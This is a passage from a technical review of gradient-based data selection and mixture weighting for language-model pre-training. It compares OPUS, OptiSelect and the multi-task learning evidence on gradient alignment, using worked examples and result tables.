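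Here $g_z$ is the gradient of candidate $z$. The second part is a redundancy penalty, which lowers the score of candidates that would repeat the parameter update of those already chosen for the batch.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the target gradient is $(1, 1)$. Two near-copies of a text would each move the parameters along $(2, 0)$, and a different text would move them along $(0, 1.9)$. Each copy starts with a score of 0.20, and the different text starts with 0.19. Once one copy is in the batch, the other's score drops to $0.20 - 0.01 \times 4 = 0.16$, which is below the different text's 0.19.

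The penalty comes from the second-order correction, which needs the Hessian of the target loss. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the loss had a curvature of 1 in every direction. The penalty therefore measures repetition but not whether the repetition is harmful, since a second step in the same direction is still useful where the loss has little curvature.

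For AdamW, $P$ divides the gradient by $\sqrt{v}$. Muon is harder to handle because it works on whole weight matrices, and its response to a gradient depends on the momentum already accumulated for that matrix. OPUS computes one fixed matrix from the optimiser's state at the start of the step and multiplies every candidate's gradient by it.

The target gradient comes from pre-training documents that resemble the questions in ten benchmarks, and the table gives average accuracy on those benchmarks. GREATS, which scores candidates with raw gradients, is included for comparison. The last column leaves out the Winograd Schema Challenge, a small test of pronoun resolution.

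| Method and training tokens | GPT-2 Large, AdamW | GPT-2 XL, Muon | GPT-2 XL, Muon, without Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, 30 billion | 39.29 | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| GREATS, 30 billion | 39.67 | 39.23 | 39.32 |
| OPUS, 30 billion | 41.43 | 41.75 | 41.05 |
| Random choice, 60 billion | 39.60 | 41.29 | 41.61 |

The AdamW result is more convincing than the Muon result. With AdamW, OPUS improved on random data selection in nine of the ten benchmarks and stayed ahead of a model trained on twice as many tokens. With Muon, nearly four-fifths of the gain comes from the Winograd test, where accuracy rose from 36.5% to 48.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between its two options. Without that test, OPUS gained 0.34 points over random data selection and fell behind the model trained on twice as many tokens.

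In a separate experiment, OPUS chose from educational web pages with middling quality ratings, while the competing methods trained on pages with higher ratings. OPUS still had the highest average score, 44.99, with GPT-2 XL and Muon.

### OptiSelect: why the spread of scores limits the gain

OPUS covers two optimisers and does not explain why selection should work better with one than another. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) compares five. Like OPUS, it keeps half of the candidates it draws at each step, favouring those with high scores.

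If all candidates score the same, selection is no better than chance. To calculate the possible gain, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi assume that scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A step on randomly chosen text lowers the target loss by about $\mu$. The top half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so a step on it lowers the loss by about

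$$\mu + 0.8\,\sigma$$

Selection raises the expected reduction from a mean of 1 to 1.4 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only to 1.04 when the standard deviation is 0.05.

Keeping only the top quarter would increase the gain from $0.8\sigma$ to $1.27\sigma$, but it takes four candidates for every one used, so the gain per candidate drawn drops from $0.40\sigma$ to $0.32\sigma$. Drawing exactly twice as many candidates as needed maximises the gain per candidate.

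This measure ignores the option of training on all the text. Two steps on random text use as much text as one step with selection, and they lower the loss by about $2\mu$. Selection lowers the loss more only if $0.8\sigma$ exceeds $\mu$, meaning the standard deviation is more than 1.25 times the mean.

In the actual training runs, the selected text mostly scored about 0.8 standard deviations above average. This confirms that a normal distribution describes the scores reasonably well, but it does not show that high-scoring text lowered the loss. Random error also spreads out the scores, and selecting text by random error is no better than selecting it at random.

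### What Lion and Muon discard

Lion keeps only the sign of each entry after mixing the new gradient with momentum, typically in a ratio of one to nine. Suppose the momentum for a parameter is 2. A candidate with gradient 5 gives $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 5 = 2.3$, and one with gradient −5 gives 1.3. Both are positive, so Lion makes the same update for both candidates even though their gradients have opposite signs. Only a gradient below −18 would reverse the update. When momentum dominates like this, nearly all candidates get the same exact score, and selecting by it approaches random choice. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi call this sign collapse.

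Muon discards a different kind of information. A matrix stretches space by certain amounts, called its singular values, along certain directions. Muon replaces the momentum matrix with the closest matrix whose singular values all equal one. It keeps the orientation and drops the stretching. For example, it turns

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

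A candidate that adds 2 to the top-left entry therefore doesn't change the step. One that adds 1 at the top right and −1 at the bottom left rotates the step by about 18 degrees.

AdamW keeps the size of every gradient entry. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi prove that its scores vary more than raw-gradient scores if the parameters that contribute most to that variation have small average squared gradients $v$. Without this condition the result can reverse. In their counterexample, two parameters contribute equally and have $v$ of 9 and 0.81, and AdamW's scores have only two-thirds of the variance of the raw ones. The proof also compares absolute spreads, but the benefit of selection over random training depends on the ratio between the spread and the mean, and dividing by small numbers increases both.

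The proofs about Lion and Muon do not cover the scores in the experiments. The exact steps of these optimisers do not split into contributions from each example, so Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi computed the scores with simpler formulas. Their formula for Muon rescales a candidate's gradient without removing the stretching.

Their formula for Lion multiplies each gradient entry by the sign of the momentum. This preserves the spread of magnitudes but can make a helpful source look harmful. If the candidate and target gradients are both −1 for some parameter, training on the candidate should help the target. But if the momentum is also negative, the formula gives $(-1) \times (-1) \times (-1) = -1$, which counts the agreement as harm. Poor results with Lion could therefore come from these reversed signs rather than from sign collapse.

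### Results for five optimisers

The models had 124 million and 720 million parameters and trained on 4.2 billion and 14 billion tokens of filtered web text. The target was a mixture of five multiple-choice tests, and the training code recomputed the target's gradient every 1,000 steps. The table shows how much selection lowered the loss compared with standard training on the same number of tokens, so negative numbers mean selection raised it. AdEMAMix is Adam with an extra, slower running average of gradients, and D-Muon is a version of Muon.

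| Optimiser | How it rescales the gradient | Target loss, 124M | Target loss, 720M | General web text, 720M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | divides by typical gradient size | 0.119 | 0.104 | −0.010 |
| AdEMAMix | divides by typical gradient size | 0.135 | 0.096 | −0.005 |
| Sophia | divides by estimated curvature | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.009 |
| Lion | keeps only signs | 0.018 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| D-Muon | equalises singular values | −0.015 | 0.049 | 0.012 |

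Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi ran each setting with a single random seed, so they have no estimate of how much the results vary by chance. The gains for AdamW and AdEMAMix are probably real, since they are several times larger than most of the others and appear at both model sizes. Differences of 0.02 could easily be noise. With D-Muon, the gain shrank towards the end of training for the smaller model but lasted throughout for the larger one.

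Sophia fits Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi's theory poorly, although they consider the results a close match overall. The theory places Sophia with AdamW among the optimisers whose scores spread widely, but Sophia's gains were about a quarter as large as AdamW's.

Selection also changed which optimiser had the lowest target loss. At 720 million parameters, D-Muon was best under standard training (2.993, against 2.995 for AdamW), but AdamW was best with selection (2.891, against 2.944 for D-Muon). Selection made the larger AdamW model slightly worse on general web text, so part of its gain on the target was a trade-off against performance on other text.

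### Adam's scores worked best even with Muon

If the preconditioned score predicts a step's effect, the formula that matches the optimiser making the step should work best. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi tested this by training with one optimiser and scoring candidates with the formula of another. When they trained with AdamW, its own formula gave the best results, and the Sophia and Lion formulas barely improved on no selection. But when they trained with D-Muon, AdamW's formula was again the best by a clear margin, and raw gradients also did better than D-Muon's own formula.

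One possible reason is that the fixed matrix describes Muon's response badly, and another is that AdamW's division reduces noise. Suppose the target gradient and a source's true gradient are both $(1, 1)$, but the source's measured entries have random errors with standard deviations of 1 and 10. The raw score averages 2 with an error of about 10. Adam would divide the entries by their typical sizes, about 1.4 and 10, which gives an average score of 0.81 with an error of 1.2. This raises the ratio of signal to noise from a fifth to two-thirds. A formula that describes the optimiser's step somewhat inaccurately could therefore still rank sources better if it reduces noise enough.

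OPUS suggests the opposite about raw gradients, since GREATS did worse than random choice under Muon. But OPUS and GREATS also differ in how they pick candidates after scoring them, and the OPUS and OptiSelect papers use different models and target text. The OptiSelect comparison isolates the scoring formula better, though it too rests on single runs. For now, AdamW's formula is the safer default even for a developer who trains with Muon.

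### Selection lost at equal tokens read

The gains in the table come from comparing models trained on the same number of tokens. To select those tokens, the method processed twice as many, with a full forward and backward pass on each. When Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi compared models at equal tokens processed, selection gave worse target loss and accuracy than standard training for all five optimisers.

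| Average accuracy on the five target tests, 720M | AdamW | D-Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Selection, same number of training tokens | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Selection, same number of tokens read | 52.6% | 50.7% |

Selection reached a given quality in fewer optimiser steps, but it did not reduce the amount of text read or the computation used. A developer with plenty of fresh text would therefore have used that computation better by training on all of it.

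The last row may exaggerate the deficit because it shows checkpoints from halfway through the selection runs, when the learning rate was still about half its peak. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls, so a run planned to end there would probably have done better. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi did not train models on that shorter schedule. The OPUS runs finished at their planned length, and with AdamW they beat training on twice as many randomly selected tokens. OPUS also uses less compute per candidate, because it scores only a short part of each sequence.

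### From single examples to whole sources

LESS, OPUS and OptiSelect choose individual examples, the last two from within a batch, whereas DoGE and DGA weight whole sources. None of the experiments tested an optimiser correction on source weights, but several of the lessons should apply to them too.

The AdamW score applies directly to whole sources. With $v$ fixed, averaging the rescaled example gradients gives the same result as rescaling their average, so a source's score is the average of its examples' scores. A developer can divide the target gradient by $\sqrt{v}$ once, using the $v$ that Adam already stores, and then take its inner product with each source gradient, without computing any extra gradients.

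The spread of scores also limits how much reweighting sources can help, and this limit is tighter than for reweighting individual examples because averaging over a source hides the differences between its examples. If only 10% of the variance in example scores lies between sources, the standard deviation of source scores is about a third of that of example scores, and the maximum gain from reweighting in one step shrinks in proportion.

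Source weighting doesn't require processing text that is then rejected, because the weights determine which text to draw. The only extra text to process is in the batches used to compute the gradients.

OptiSelect also provides some evidence on how often to refresh the target gradient. In 10,000-step runs with AdamW, the target loss was 3.717 with a refresh every 500 steps, 3.718 with one every 1,000, and 3.824 when the gradient stayed the same for the whole run. A developer who updates source weights every few hundred steps could therefore probably reuse a target gradient for several updates.

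Assuming a fixed $v$ is less safe for sources than for single batches. Suppose source A has gradient $(1, 0)$, source B has $(0, 1)$ and the target has $(1, 1)$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and no noise, the combined gradient is $(0.9, 0.1)$, and Adam divides it by the same numbers to give a step of $(1, 1)$. The corrected scores are 1.1 for A and 10 for B, which suggests a large benefit from moving weight to B. But after a move to equal weights, the step returns to $(1, 1)$ once $v$ has adjusted. The benefit disappears within about 20 steps if the running average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, or about 1,000 steps if it keeps 99.9%. Noise and shared parameters make real sources less extreme, but a corrected score can still exaggerate the value of a source that currently has little weight.

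## Tests of the signal in multi-task learning

Years before researchers used gradient agreement to weight text corpora, they tested in multi-task learning whether it indicates that training on one task helps another. In multi-task learning, one network learns several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a photograph and estimating their distance. The tasks share most of the network's parameters, so a step on one task changes performance on the others, much as a step on one data source changes the loss on another.

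Gradient agreement could predict the loss at the end of training, performance on unseen data, or the effect of the next step on the training loss. Calculus supports the last prediction if the step is short. The other two have to be tested by experiment, and a method can succeed on one and fail on the other.

### Using a second task only while it agrees

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, study a main task, which is the only one that matters, and an auxiliary task that is there to help it. Their rule compares the two gradients at every step. If the cosine similarity is zero or positive, the model trains on both tasks, and if it is negative, the model trains on the main task alone. Another version scales the auxiliary gradient by the cosine:

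$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{main}} + \max(0, \cos)\, \nabla L_{\text{aux}}\big)$$

In their one-parameter example, the main loss is $(\theta - 10)^2$ and the auxiliary loss is $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ rises, so the cosine is 1. At $\theta = 5$, the main loss still falls as $\theta$ rises but the auxiliary loss increases, so the cosine is −1. The rule uses the auxiliary task until $\theta$ reaches 0 and then drops it, so that $\theta$ can continue to 10. Training on the sum of the two losses would stop at 5.

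Du and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the scaled rule converges to a local minimum of the main training loss. Training on the main task alone does that too, so the theorem shows that the auxiliary task cannot prevent convergence, but not that it helps. The theorem also does not cover performance on unseen data or guarantee the speed of convergence. In one of their toy examples, the main loss has a plateau around the auxiliary task's minimum, and the rule takes longer to converge than training on the main task alone.

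They point out that even a cosine of 1 gives a developer little information, because adding a perfectly aligned gradient has the same effect as raising the learning rate. In their view, most of the benefit of an auxiliary task comes from the part of its gradient that differs from the main task's, because the model can learn features from it that become useful later.

The experiments partly support the rule. When networks learnt to recognise two kinds of image, the cosine was higher for related pairs, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for unrelated ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. For the unrelated pairs, training with the rule eventually matched the test accuracy of training on the main task alone, but the rule began to block the auxiliary task only after about 15,000 steps.

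A test on handwritten digits was less favourable. The main task used upright digits and the auxiliary task used the same digits rotated. The table gives the error on unseen upright digits, averaged over 10 runs.

| Rotation | Main task alone | Both tasks throughout | Du and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |
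| 180° | 2.20% | 2.23% | 2.21% |

At 135 degrees, the rule removed only a third of the harm. The remaining gap of 0.26 points is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is consistent with the theorem, because a model can minimise its training loss and still do worse on new digits.

The rule did worse in later comparisons. *ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it against equal weights for all tasks, along with a method that sets the weights from gradient inner products, as DoGE does. The table shows the average change in performance relative to training on each target task alone.

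| Method | Indoor scenes (NYUv2) | Six image styles (DomainNet) | Few labelled images (CIFAR-10, SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.3% | −9.6% | +30.7% |
| Du and colleagues' rule | +0.1% | −11.0% | +35.6% |
| Weights from inner products | +0.2% | −14.8% | +29.8% |

The rule beat equal weights on one of the three benchmarks, and the inner-product method on none. A fourth comparison, on shopping recommendations, lists identical scores for the rule and an unrelated method, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong. On DomainNet, the rule should have dropped the harmful tasks and roughly matched training on the target alone. On Quickdraw, a collection of rough sketches, accuracy was 73.0% with the target alone, 50.8% with equal weights and 56.6% with the rule.

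Noise is a likely reason. Jiang and colleagues found that gradients from different image styles were usually nearly at right angles. When the true cosine is close to zero, random error in a small batch determines its sign, and the rule then keeps a harmful task in about half of the steps. Noise can also make the rule reject useful guidance. In a navigation game where a teacher's advice was always right, Du and colleagues' rule did worse than following the teacher at every step.

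### Gradient similarity between languages

Evidence from machine translation suggests that gradient cosines reflect real relationships. Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, trained 375-million-parameter models to translate between English and 25 other languages. Every 1,000 steps, they computed each language's gradient on the same 3,000 sentences, available in all 25 languages. The cosines between these gradients, averaged over training, grouped the languages by family. The European languages formed a large cluster, with the Slavic languages in a smaller cluster inside it.

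They then trained a series of models on English-to-French translation together with one other language, such as Spanish or Hindi. Partner languages whose gradients had a higher cosine with the French gradients led to better French translations on the test set, as measured by BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. This is direct evidence about performance on unseen data after full training. However, it could be guessed without gradients that Spanish is a better partner for French than Hindi is, and the experiment does not show that the cosine gives any information beyond how closely the languages are related.

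A cosine is symmetric, so it also cannot show which of two languages will benefit from joint training. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a model that translates from English into French, Czech, Hindi and Turkish with a separate model for each language. Joint training raised the BLEU score for Hindi from 5.8 to 13.7 but lowered the score for French from 41.8 to 37.2, probably because Hindi had little data of its own and French had plenty.

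Wang and colleagues also found lower cosines when they cut the batch from 500,000 tokens to 125,000, and suggest that large batches better reflect the true relationships between languages. That is plausible, but noise in small batches moves measured cosines towards zero even if the true gradients are unchanged.

When the cosine between two languages' gradients falls below its recent average, their training method, Gradient Vaccine, adds some of one gradient to the other until the cosine returns to that average. In the four-language experiment, the average BLEU score rose from 22.5 to 23.9 for translation from English and from 25.6 to 26.3 for translation into English. PCGrad, an earlier method that only removes conflicts between gradients, reached 22.7 and 25.8.

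An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it changes more than alignment. The best version alters only the gradients of the two languages with little data, Hindi and Turkish, by adding parts of the other languages' gradients. This gives those other languages more weight in each step. French gained 2.0 points, the most of the four languages, and some of that gain may have come from its larger weight.

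### Measuring the step instead of the angle

A developer can also take the step and see what happens. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, train all tasks in one network and regularly test what a step on task $i$ would do to the loss on task $j$:

$$\text{affinity}(i \to j) = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after a step on } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}$$

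The affinity score used by Fifty and colleagues matches, for a very short step, the share of a target's loss that GRAPE estimates from gradients. For a longer step, the score also captures curvature. The score from one task to another can differ from the score in the reverse direction. Fifty and colleagues average the scores over training, divide the tasks into groups with high affinity, and train a separate network for each group.

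They compared this method with grouping by cosine similarity, using nine tasks, each to recognise one attribute of faces in photographs. To find the best groupings, they trained networks on all 511 combinations of the tasks. The table gives the sum of the nine test error rates, which was 50.00 when one network learnt every task.

| Grouping method | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
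| Cosine similarity | 49.86 | 50.63 | 49.51 |
| Measured one-step effect | 49.66 | 49.52 | 49.49 |
| Best grouping | 49.37 | 48.92 | 48.57 |

On the face attributes, grouping by measured effect was clearly better than grouping by cosine only with three groups, where grouping by cosine did worse than no grouping. About 70% of the gap between the two methods there comes from a single attribute. With four groups, both achieved only about a third of the improvement from the best grouping, though this comparison is somewhat unfair to them because Fifty and colleagues picked the best grouping by its test error. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, the two methods performed equally well, but computing the cosines took 140 more GPU-hours.

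The one-step effect was a useful but unreliable guide to the best partner for each task. Choosing partners by this effect gave the best of the eight possible partners for two of the nine attributes and a better partner than a random choice for five more. For one attribute the chosen partner was no better than random, and for another it was the worst, though there the affinities of all the candidates were almost equal.

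Fifty and colleagues also tested whether measuring the loss on validation images instead of training images changed their results. The two sets of affinities had a correlation of 0.98 and led to equally good groupings. In this setting, then, a step's effect on the training loss closely predicted its effect on the loss for unseen data. Most of the error in predicting the best partners must therefore have come from extrapolating single steps to a whole training run.

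Two further results show why that extrapolation is difficult. Groupings based on affinities from the first quarter of training improved on random groupings by 3.7%, compared with 5.1% for affinities from the whole run. Which tasks help each other also depends partly on the training settings. When Fifty and colleagues took the best groupings at twice the usual learning rate and used them at the usual rate, accuracy was 1.2–3.2% lower than with the best groupings for the usual rate.

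A ranking of tasks that is correct for single steps on each task can still be wrong for a mixture. In their example, the loss on task A is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + 10x_2^2)$ and the model starts at $(-2, -1)$, where the loss is 7. A step on task B lowers it to 6.96 and a step on task C to 6.98, so B looks more helpful. But a step that combines A with C lowers A's loss more than one that combines A with B. B mainly helps along the steep $x_2$ direction, where A's own gradient already moves the model most, while C helps along $x_1$, where A's gradient moves it much less. Similarly, a data source that mostly repeats the rest of a mixture can look helpful on its own but add little to the mixture.

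### One step on DomainNet

The clearest counter-evidence on unseen data comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested the prediction on individual steps. DomainNet contains about 600,000 images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and rough sketches. They started with a network that had already learnt from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained it on one target style for 25,000 steps. Then they repeated the following procedure from that same checkpoint:

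1. Draw a batch of target images and a batch from the auxiliary styles, and compute the cosine between their gradients.
2. Take one step on the target gradient alone.
3. Return to the checkpoint and take one step on the target gradient plus the auxiliary gradient, multiplied by a weight between 1/16 and 1.
4. Compare the two resulting models on validation images in the target style. The difference is the transfer gain.

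The cosine between gradients was not strongly correlated with the transfer gain. Some conflicting gradients helped, and the harm was sometimes greater when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that negative transfer can occur without gradient conflict, and that conflict does not always cause it.

The derivation of gradient alignment predicts this kind of one-step effect, but the experiment differs from the derivation in several ways, each of which would weaken the correlation. The derivation predicts a change in loss on the data that supplied the target gradient, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured performance on other images. They also used the cosine instead of the inner product. Few of their cosines were far from zero, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Their batches of 48 images gave noisy gradients.

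Step length could explain why close agreement between gradients sometimes did harm. Adding an auxiliary gradient that points the same way as the target gradient makes the step longer, so the combined step may overshoot when the target step alone would not.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sign of a noisy cosine poorly predicts the effect of a single update late in training. It is weaker evidence about weights for text sources, which depend on gradients averaged over much more data. It covers two target styles with one checkpoint for each, and a one-step test cannot show how a different mixture would change the model over a full run.

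### When conflict helps on unseen data

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a conflicting task can act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Weight decay, the standard example, often conflicts with the gradient of the training loss but can still improve performance on new data. They saw a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with a weight-decay penalty in place of the auxiliary styles.

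Suppose a model has one parameter, with a training loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2$ and a loss on unseen data of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$. At $\theta = 2.5$, the model has begun to overfit. The training gradient is −0.5, and the gradient of the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ is 2.5. Their inner product is −1.25, so a small step that reduces the penalty raises the training loss. But the gradient on unseen data is +0.5, and its inner product with the penalty's gradient is +1.25, so the same step lowers the loss on unseen data.

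Gradient alignment fails in this example only because the target gradient comes from data that the model has overfitted. A target gradient from held-out examples would have the right sign. This matters more when the training data repeat often. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, 25,000 batches of 48 images make 1.2 million draws, so the model trained on each image in the target style at least twice on average, and probably far more often. For language models, the regularising effect of gradient conflict is therefore mainly a concern with small sources that a run repeats many times.

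Jiang and colleagues consider the match between training and test data more important than gradient conflict. They argue that adding auxiliary tasks hurts performance when it moves the distribution of the training data further from that of the test data. To measure the mismatch, they trained a model at each auxiliary weight and checked how confident it was on test images. With paintings as the target, a small amount of auxiliary data raised confidence and performance, but a large amount lowered both. With Quickdraw as the target, every increase in auxiliary data lowered both.

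These results come from complete training runs, so they are better evidence of final performance than the one-step test. But confidence on the test set tends to rise and fall with accuracy, so the two measures would probably move together even if distribution shift were not the cause. The measure also doesn't help in choosing weights with little compute, since calculating it requires a trained model for every weight.

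### Do tasks have to share training examples?

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that comparing gradients is informative only if the tasks share training examples. If this were true of text, it would undermine gradient alignment between sources, which share almost no documents after deduplication.

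Zhang and Cheng's tasks are properties of molecules, such as different kinds of toxicity. If one laboratory tests a set of molecules for liver damage and another tests a different set for heart damage, the two tasks' gradients differ partly because the molecules differ. Zhang and Cheng argue that this makes it impossible to tell how the properties themselves are related. They define overlap as the number of molecules labeled for both tasks divided by the number labeled for at least one.

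To find out how much overlap is enough, they took a dataset with complete labels and removed the overlap in stages. At each stage, they compared the gradient cosines of task pairs with the correlations between the tasks' labels. The agreement was 0.79 with full overlap, 0.70 with 50%, 0.53 with 40% and 0.25 with 30%. They fitted a curve to these results and placed the threshold at about 30%.

The label correlations also became less reliable, because Zhang and Cheng calculated them only from molecules with both labels. They estimate that this unreliability accounts for about half of the decline. They acknowledge that they cannot fully separate failures of the gradients from failures of the label correlations used to judge them.

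They also offer a proof sketch that without overlap, gradients contain no information about how tasks are related. It rests on the claim that gradients from separate samples are independent once the model's parameters are fixed. This is true of the sampling errors but not of the average gradients, which depend on the tasks. If a developer splits Wikipedia's articles at random into two halves, large batches from each half will have nearly identical gradients. The halves do not overlap, yet their gradients correctly show that training on one helps with the other.

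A simpler explanation, correlated sampling error, could account for at least part of the decline. When two tasks use the same batch of molecules, their sampling errors are correlated, which adds an extra term to the measured inner product. Suppose the tasks' average gradients are at right angles, but the inner product of their gradients on the same molecule averages 16 because the labels tend to agree. The measured inner product then averages $16/32 = 0.5$ in a shared batch of 32 molecules, but zero, the true value, in separate batches. Sharing a batch therefore makes gradient similarities resemble label correlations, and this effect weakens as the overlap shrinks. Zhang and Cheng used batches of 32 and averaged the cosines over the last fifth of training, when average gradients are often small and the extra term matters most.

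The correlation of 0.71 between gradient cosine and the benefit of joint training comes from a different experiment, which did not vary the overlap. Zhang and Cheng trained models for all 66 pairs of 12 toxicity tests, with complete labels for every molecule, and compared them with single-test models. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. This is some of the better evidence that gradient similarity can predict full training results, but it cannot support a cosine threshold. The pairs are also not independent, since each test appears in 11 of them, and averaging the benefit over both tests hides cases in which one gained at the other's expense.

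Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained a network on 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity and 800 of hardness, mostly from different alloys, together with a smaller classification task. Kang reports angles of 66–75 degrees between task gradients, or cosines of about 0.26 to 0.41. Du and colleagues' rule would have allowed joint training at these angles. Yet under joint training, the share of variation that the model explained fell from 0.90 to 0.84 for resistivity and from 0.83 to 0.72 for hardness. The cosines may have been misleading because the tasks had few alloys in common or because the data were imbalanced 65 to 1, and the study cannot separate the two.

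### Text sources share a task instead of documents

The argument about shared examples depends on the purpose of the comparison. Zhang and Cheng want to know how two properties are related, so differences between the molecules are a nuisance. Sources in a text corpus share one task, next-token prediction, with the same output layer and vocabulary. They differ in their text, so a developer needs the measurement to include the difference in distribution.

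Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, show that transfer depends on the tasks' inputs as well as on the rules linking inputs to outputs. They created two source tasks with the same rule but different inputs. One source had inputs distributed like those of the target task and helped it. The other harmed the target when the source was small and helped only once it had many more examples. A measure that compared only the rules would have scored the two sources equally.

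The derivation of gradient alignment does not require shared documents either. In their translation work, Wang and colleagues used 3,000 sentences available in every language, but they also computed gradients for eight languages on public test sets that were not translations of one another. The cosines again grouped the languages by family.

Zhang and Cheng note that text tasks may have no overlap and that their threshold needs separate testing on text. Batch size probably matters more than overlap for text. A developer could check this by increasing the batch size while keeping the sources free of shared documents. If the measured alignment then predicts transfer better, noise was the problem and shared documents were unnecessary.

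## Tests of the signal in language-model pre-training

A more direct test of gradient alignment than the multi-task experiments is to train a language model to a checkpoint, continue training briefly on many different mixtures, and measure how the loss on each source changes. If the signal works, gradient inner products computed at the checkpoint should agree with the measured changes. Chen, Hu and colleagues made this comparison in *Aioli*, and DoGE did much worse in it than in Fan and colleagues' own experiments.

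### A linear law for short stretches of training

Chen, Hu and colleagues divide training into rounds and assume that the loss on source $i$ after the next round depends linearly on the weights used in that round:

$$L_i^{\text{next}} = L_i^{\text{now}} - \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\alpha_j$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ of the effect matrix $A$ is the amount by which the loss on source $i$ would fall if the whole round used text from source $j$. A negative entry means the loss would rise. Several weighting methods fit this linear form and differ mainly in how they fill in $A$. DoGE uses inner products of gradients, up to a common scale. The first-order estimate justifies this choice for one short step of plain gradient descent, but for a longer round both the linear form and the values of the entries need testing.

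To test the linear form, they trained 160-million-parameter models on two or three SlimPajama sources for 2,000 steps, then continued training for 100 steps on each of nine or ten mixtures. They also compared 40 mixtures of all seven sources over 5,000 steps. The linear law fit the resulting losses with an average $R^2$ of 0.947, so the loss responds almost linearly to the weights over far more than one step.

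The fit was weaker later in training. The average $R^2$ was 0.815 when starting from a half-trained version of Pythia-160M, an openly released language model, and 0.830 when starting from the fully trained version. For the fully trained model, the typical prediction error was about as small as it had been early in training. $R^2$ was lower mainly because changing the mixture changed the losses less, so the same error was larger relative to the effect. On nine instruction-following tasks, the average $R^2$ was only 0.419, and the law did worst on tasks with yes/no or multiple-choice answers.

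The linear law fit less well when Chen, Hu and colleagues mixed Books with C4, with an $R^2$ of 0.721. Raising the share of Books lowered the loss on Books up to a point and then increased it, so a model could predict books better if it was also trained on some web text. A linear law can't describe this reversal because it only lets the loss move in one direction as the share of Books rises.

Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the runs were short compared with the amount of book text available. Each batch had only eight sequences, so a batch containing only books may have been too uniform for the model to learn from well. The turn came at mixtures with a high average loss, far from the best mixture. A curved law fitted to complete runs predicted an optimum of 18% Books, and a search over actual runs found 20%.

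### How well inner products match the measured effects

A linear law can fit well even if a method uses the wrong values in it. To check these values, Chen, Hu and colleagues ran each method for 500 to 1,500 steps, recorded its effect matrix, and fitted a second matrix to the losses measured after 100 further steps on different mixtures. They then summed each column. A source's column sum is its total effect on all sources, which determines whether its weight rises or falls. For DoGE, this sum equals the alignment score.

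The agreement score is the average of the cosine similarity and the rank correlation between the two sets of column sums. Over the settings with two or three sources, this score correlated with how much a method improved on uniform weights ($R^2 = 0.491$). The correlation rests on at most 20 points. It supports the general idea that accurate effect estimates lead to better mixtures, but because it pools all the methods, it does not show how accurate DoGE's estimates were.

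The agreement score also heavily penalizes ranking similar sources in the wrong order. With two sources, the rank correlation can only be 1 or −1. If the measured column sums are 0.274 and 0.282 and a method estimates 0.29 and 0.27, the cosine is 0.999 but the agreement score is about zero, even though misordering two such similar sources would do little harm.

The table shows how each method's average perplexity differed from the uniform baseline's. Negative numbers are improvements. DoReMi sets weights from differences in loss, and DML fits a regression to ten complete runs. Skill-It trains a separate model on each source and measures how that model's loss changes on all the others.

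| Sources | Uniform | DoGE | DoReMi | DML | Skill-It | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | 16.53 | +0.42 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | 35.99 | +0.18 | +5.30 | −0.11 | +0.55 | −0.34 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.19 | −0.68 | −0.22 | −0.64 | −0.73 | −0.44 |
| arXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.11 | +1.84 | −0.39 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.23 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.58 | +0.60 | +6.90 | +0.24 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
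| All seven | 26.43 | +0.95 | +0.70 | +1.64 | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| Extra full-length runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | one per source | 0 |
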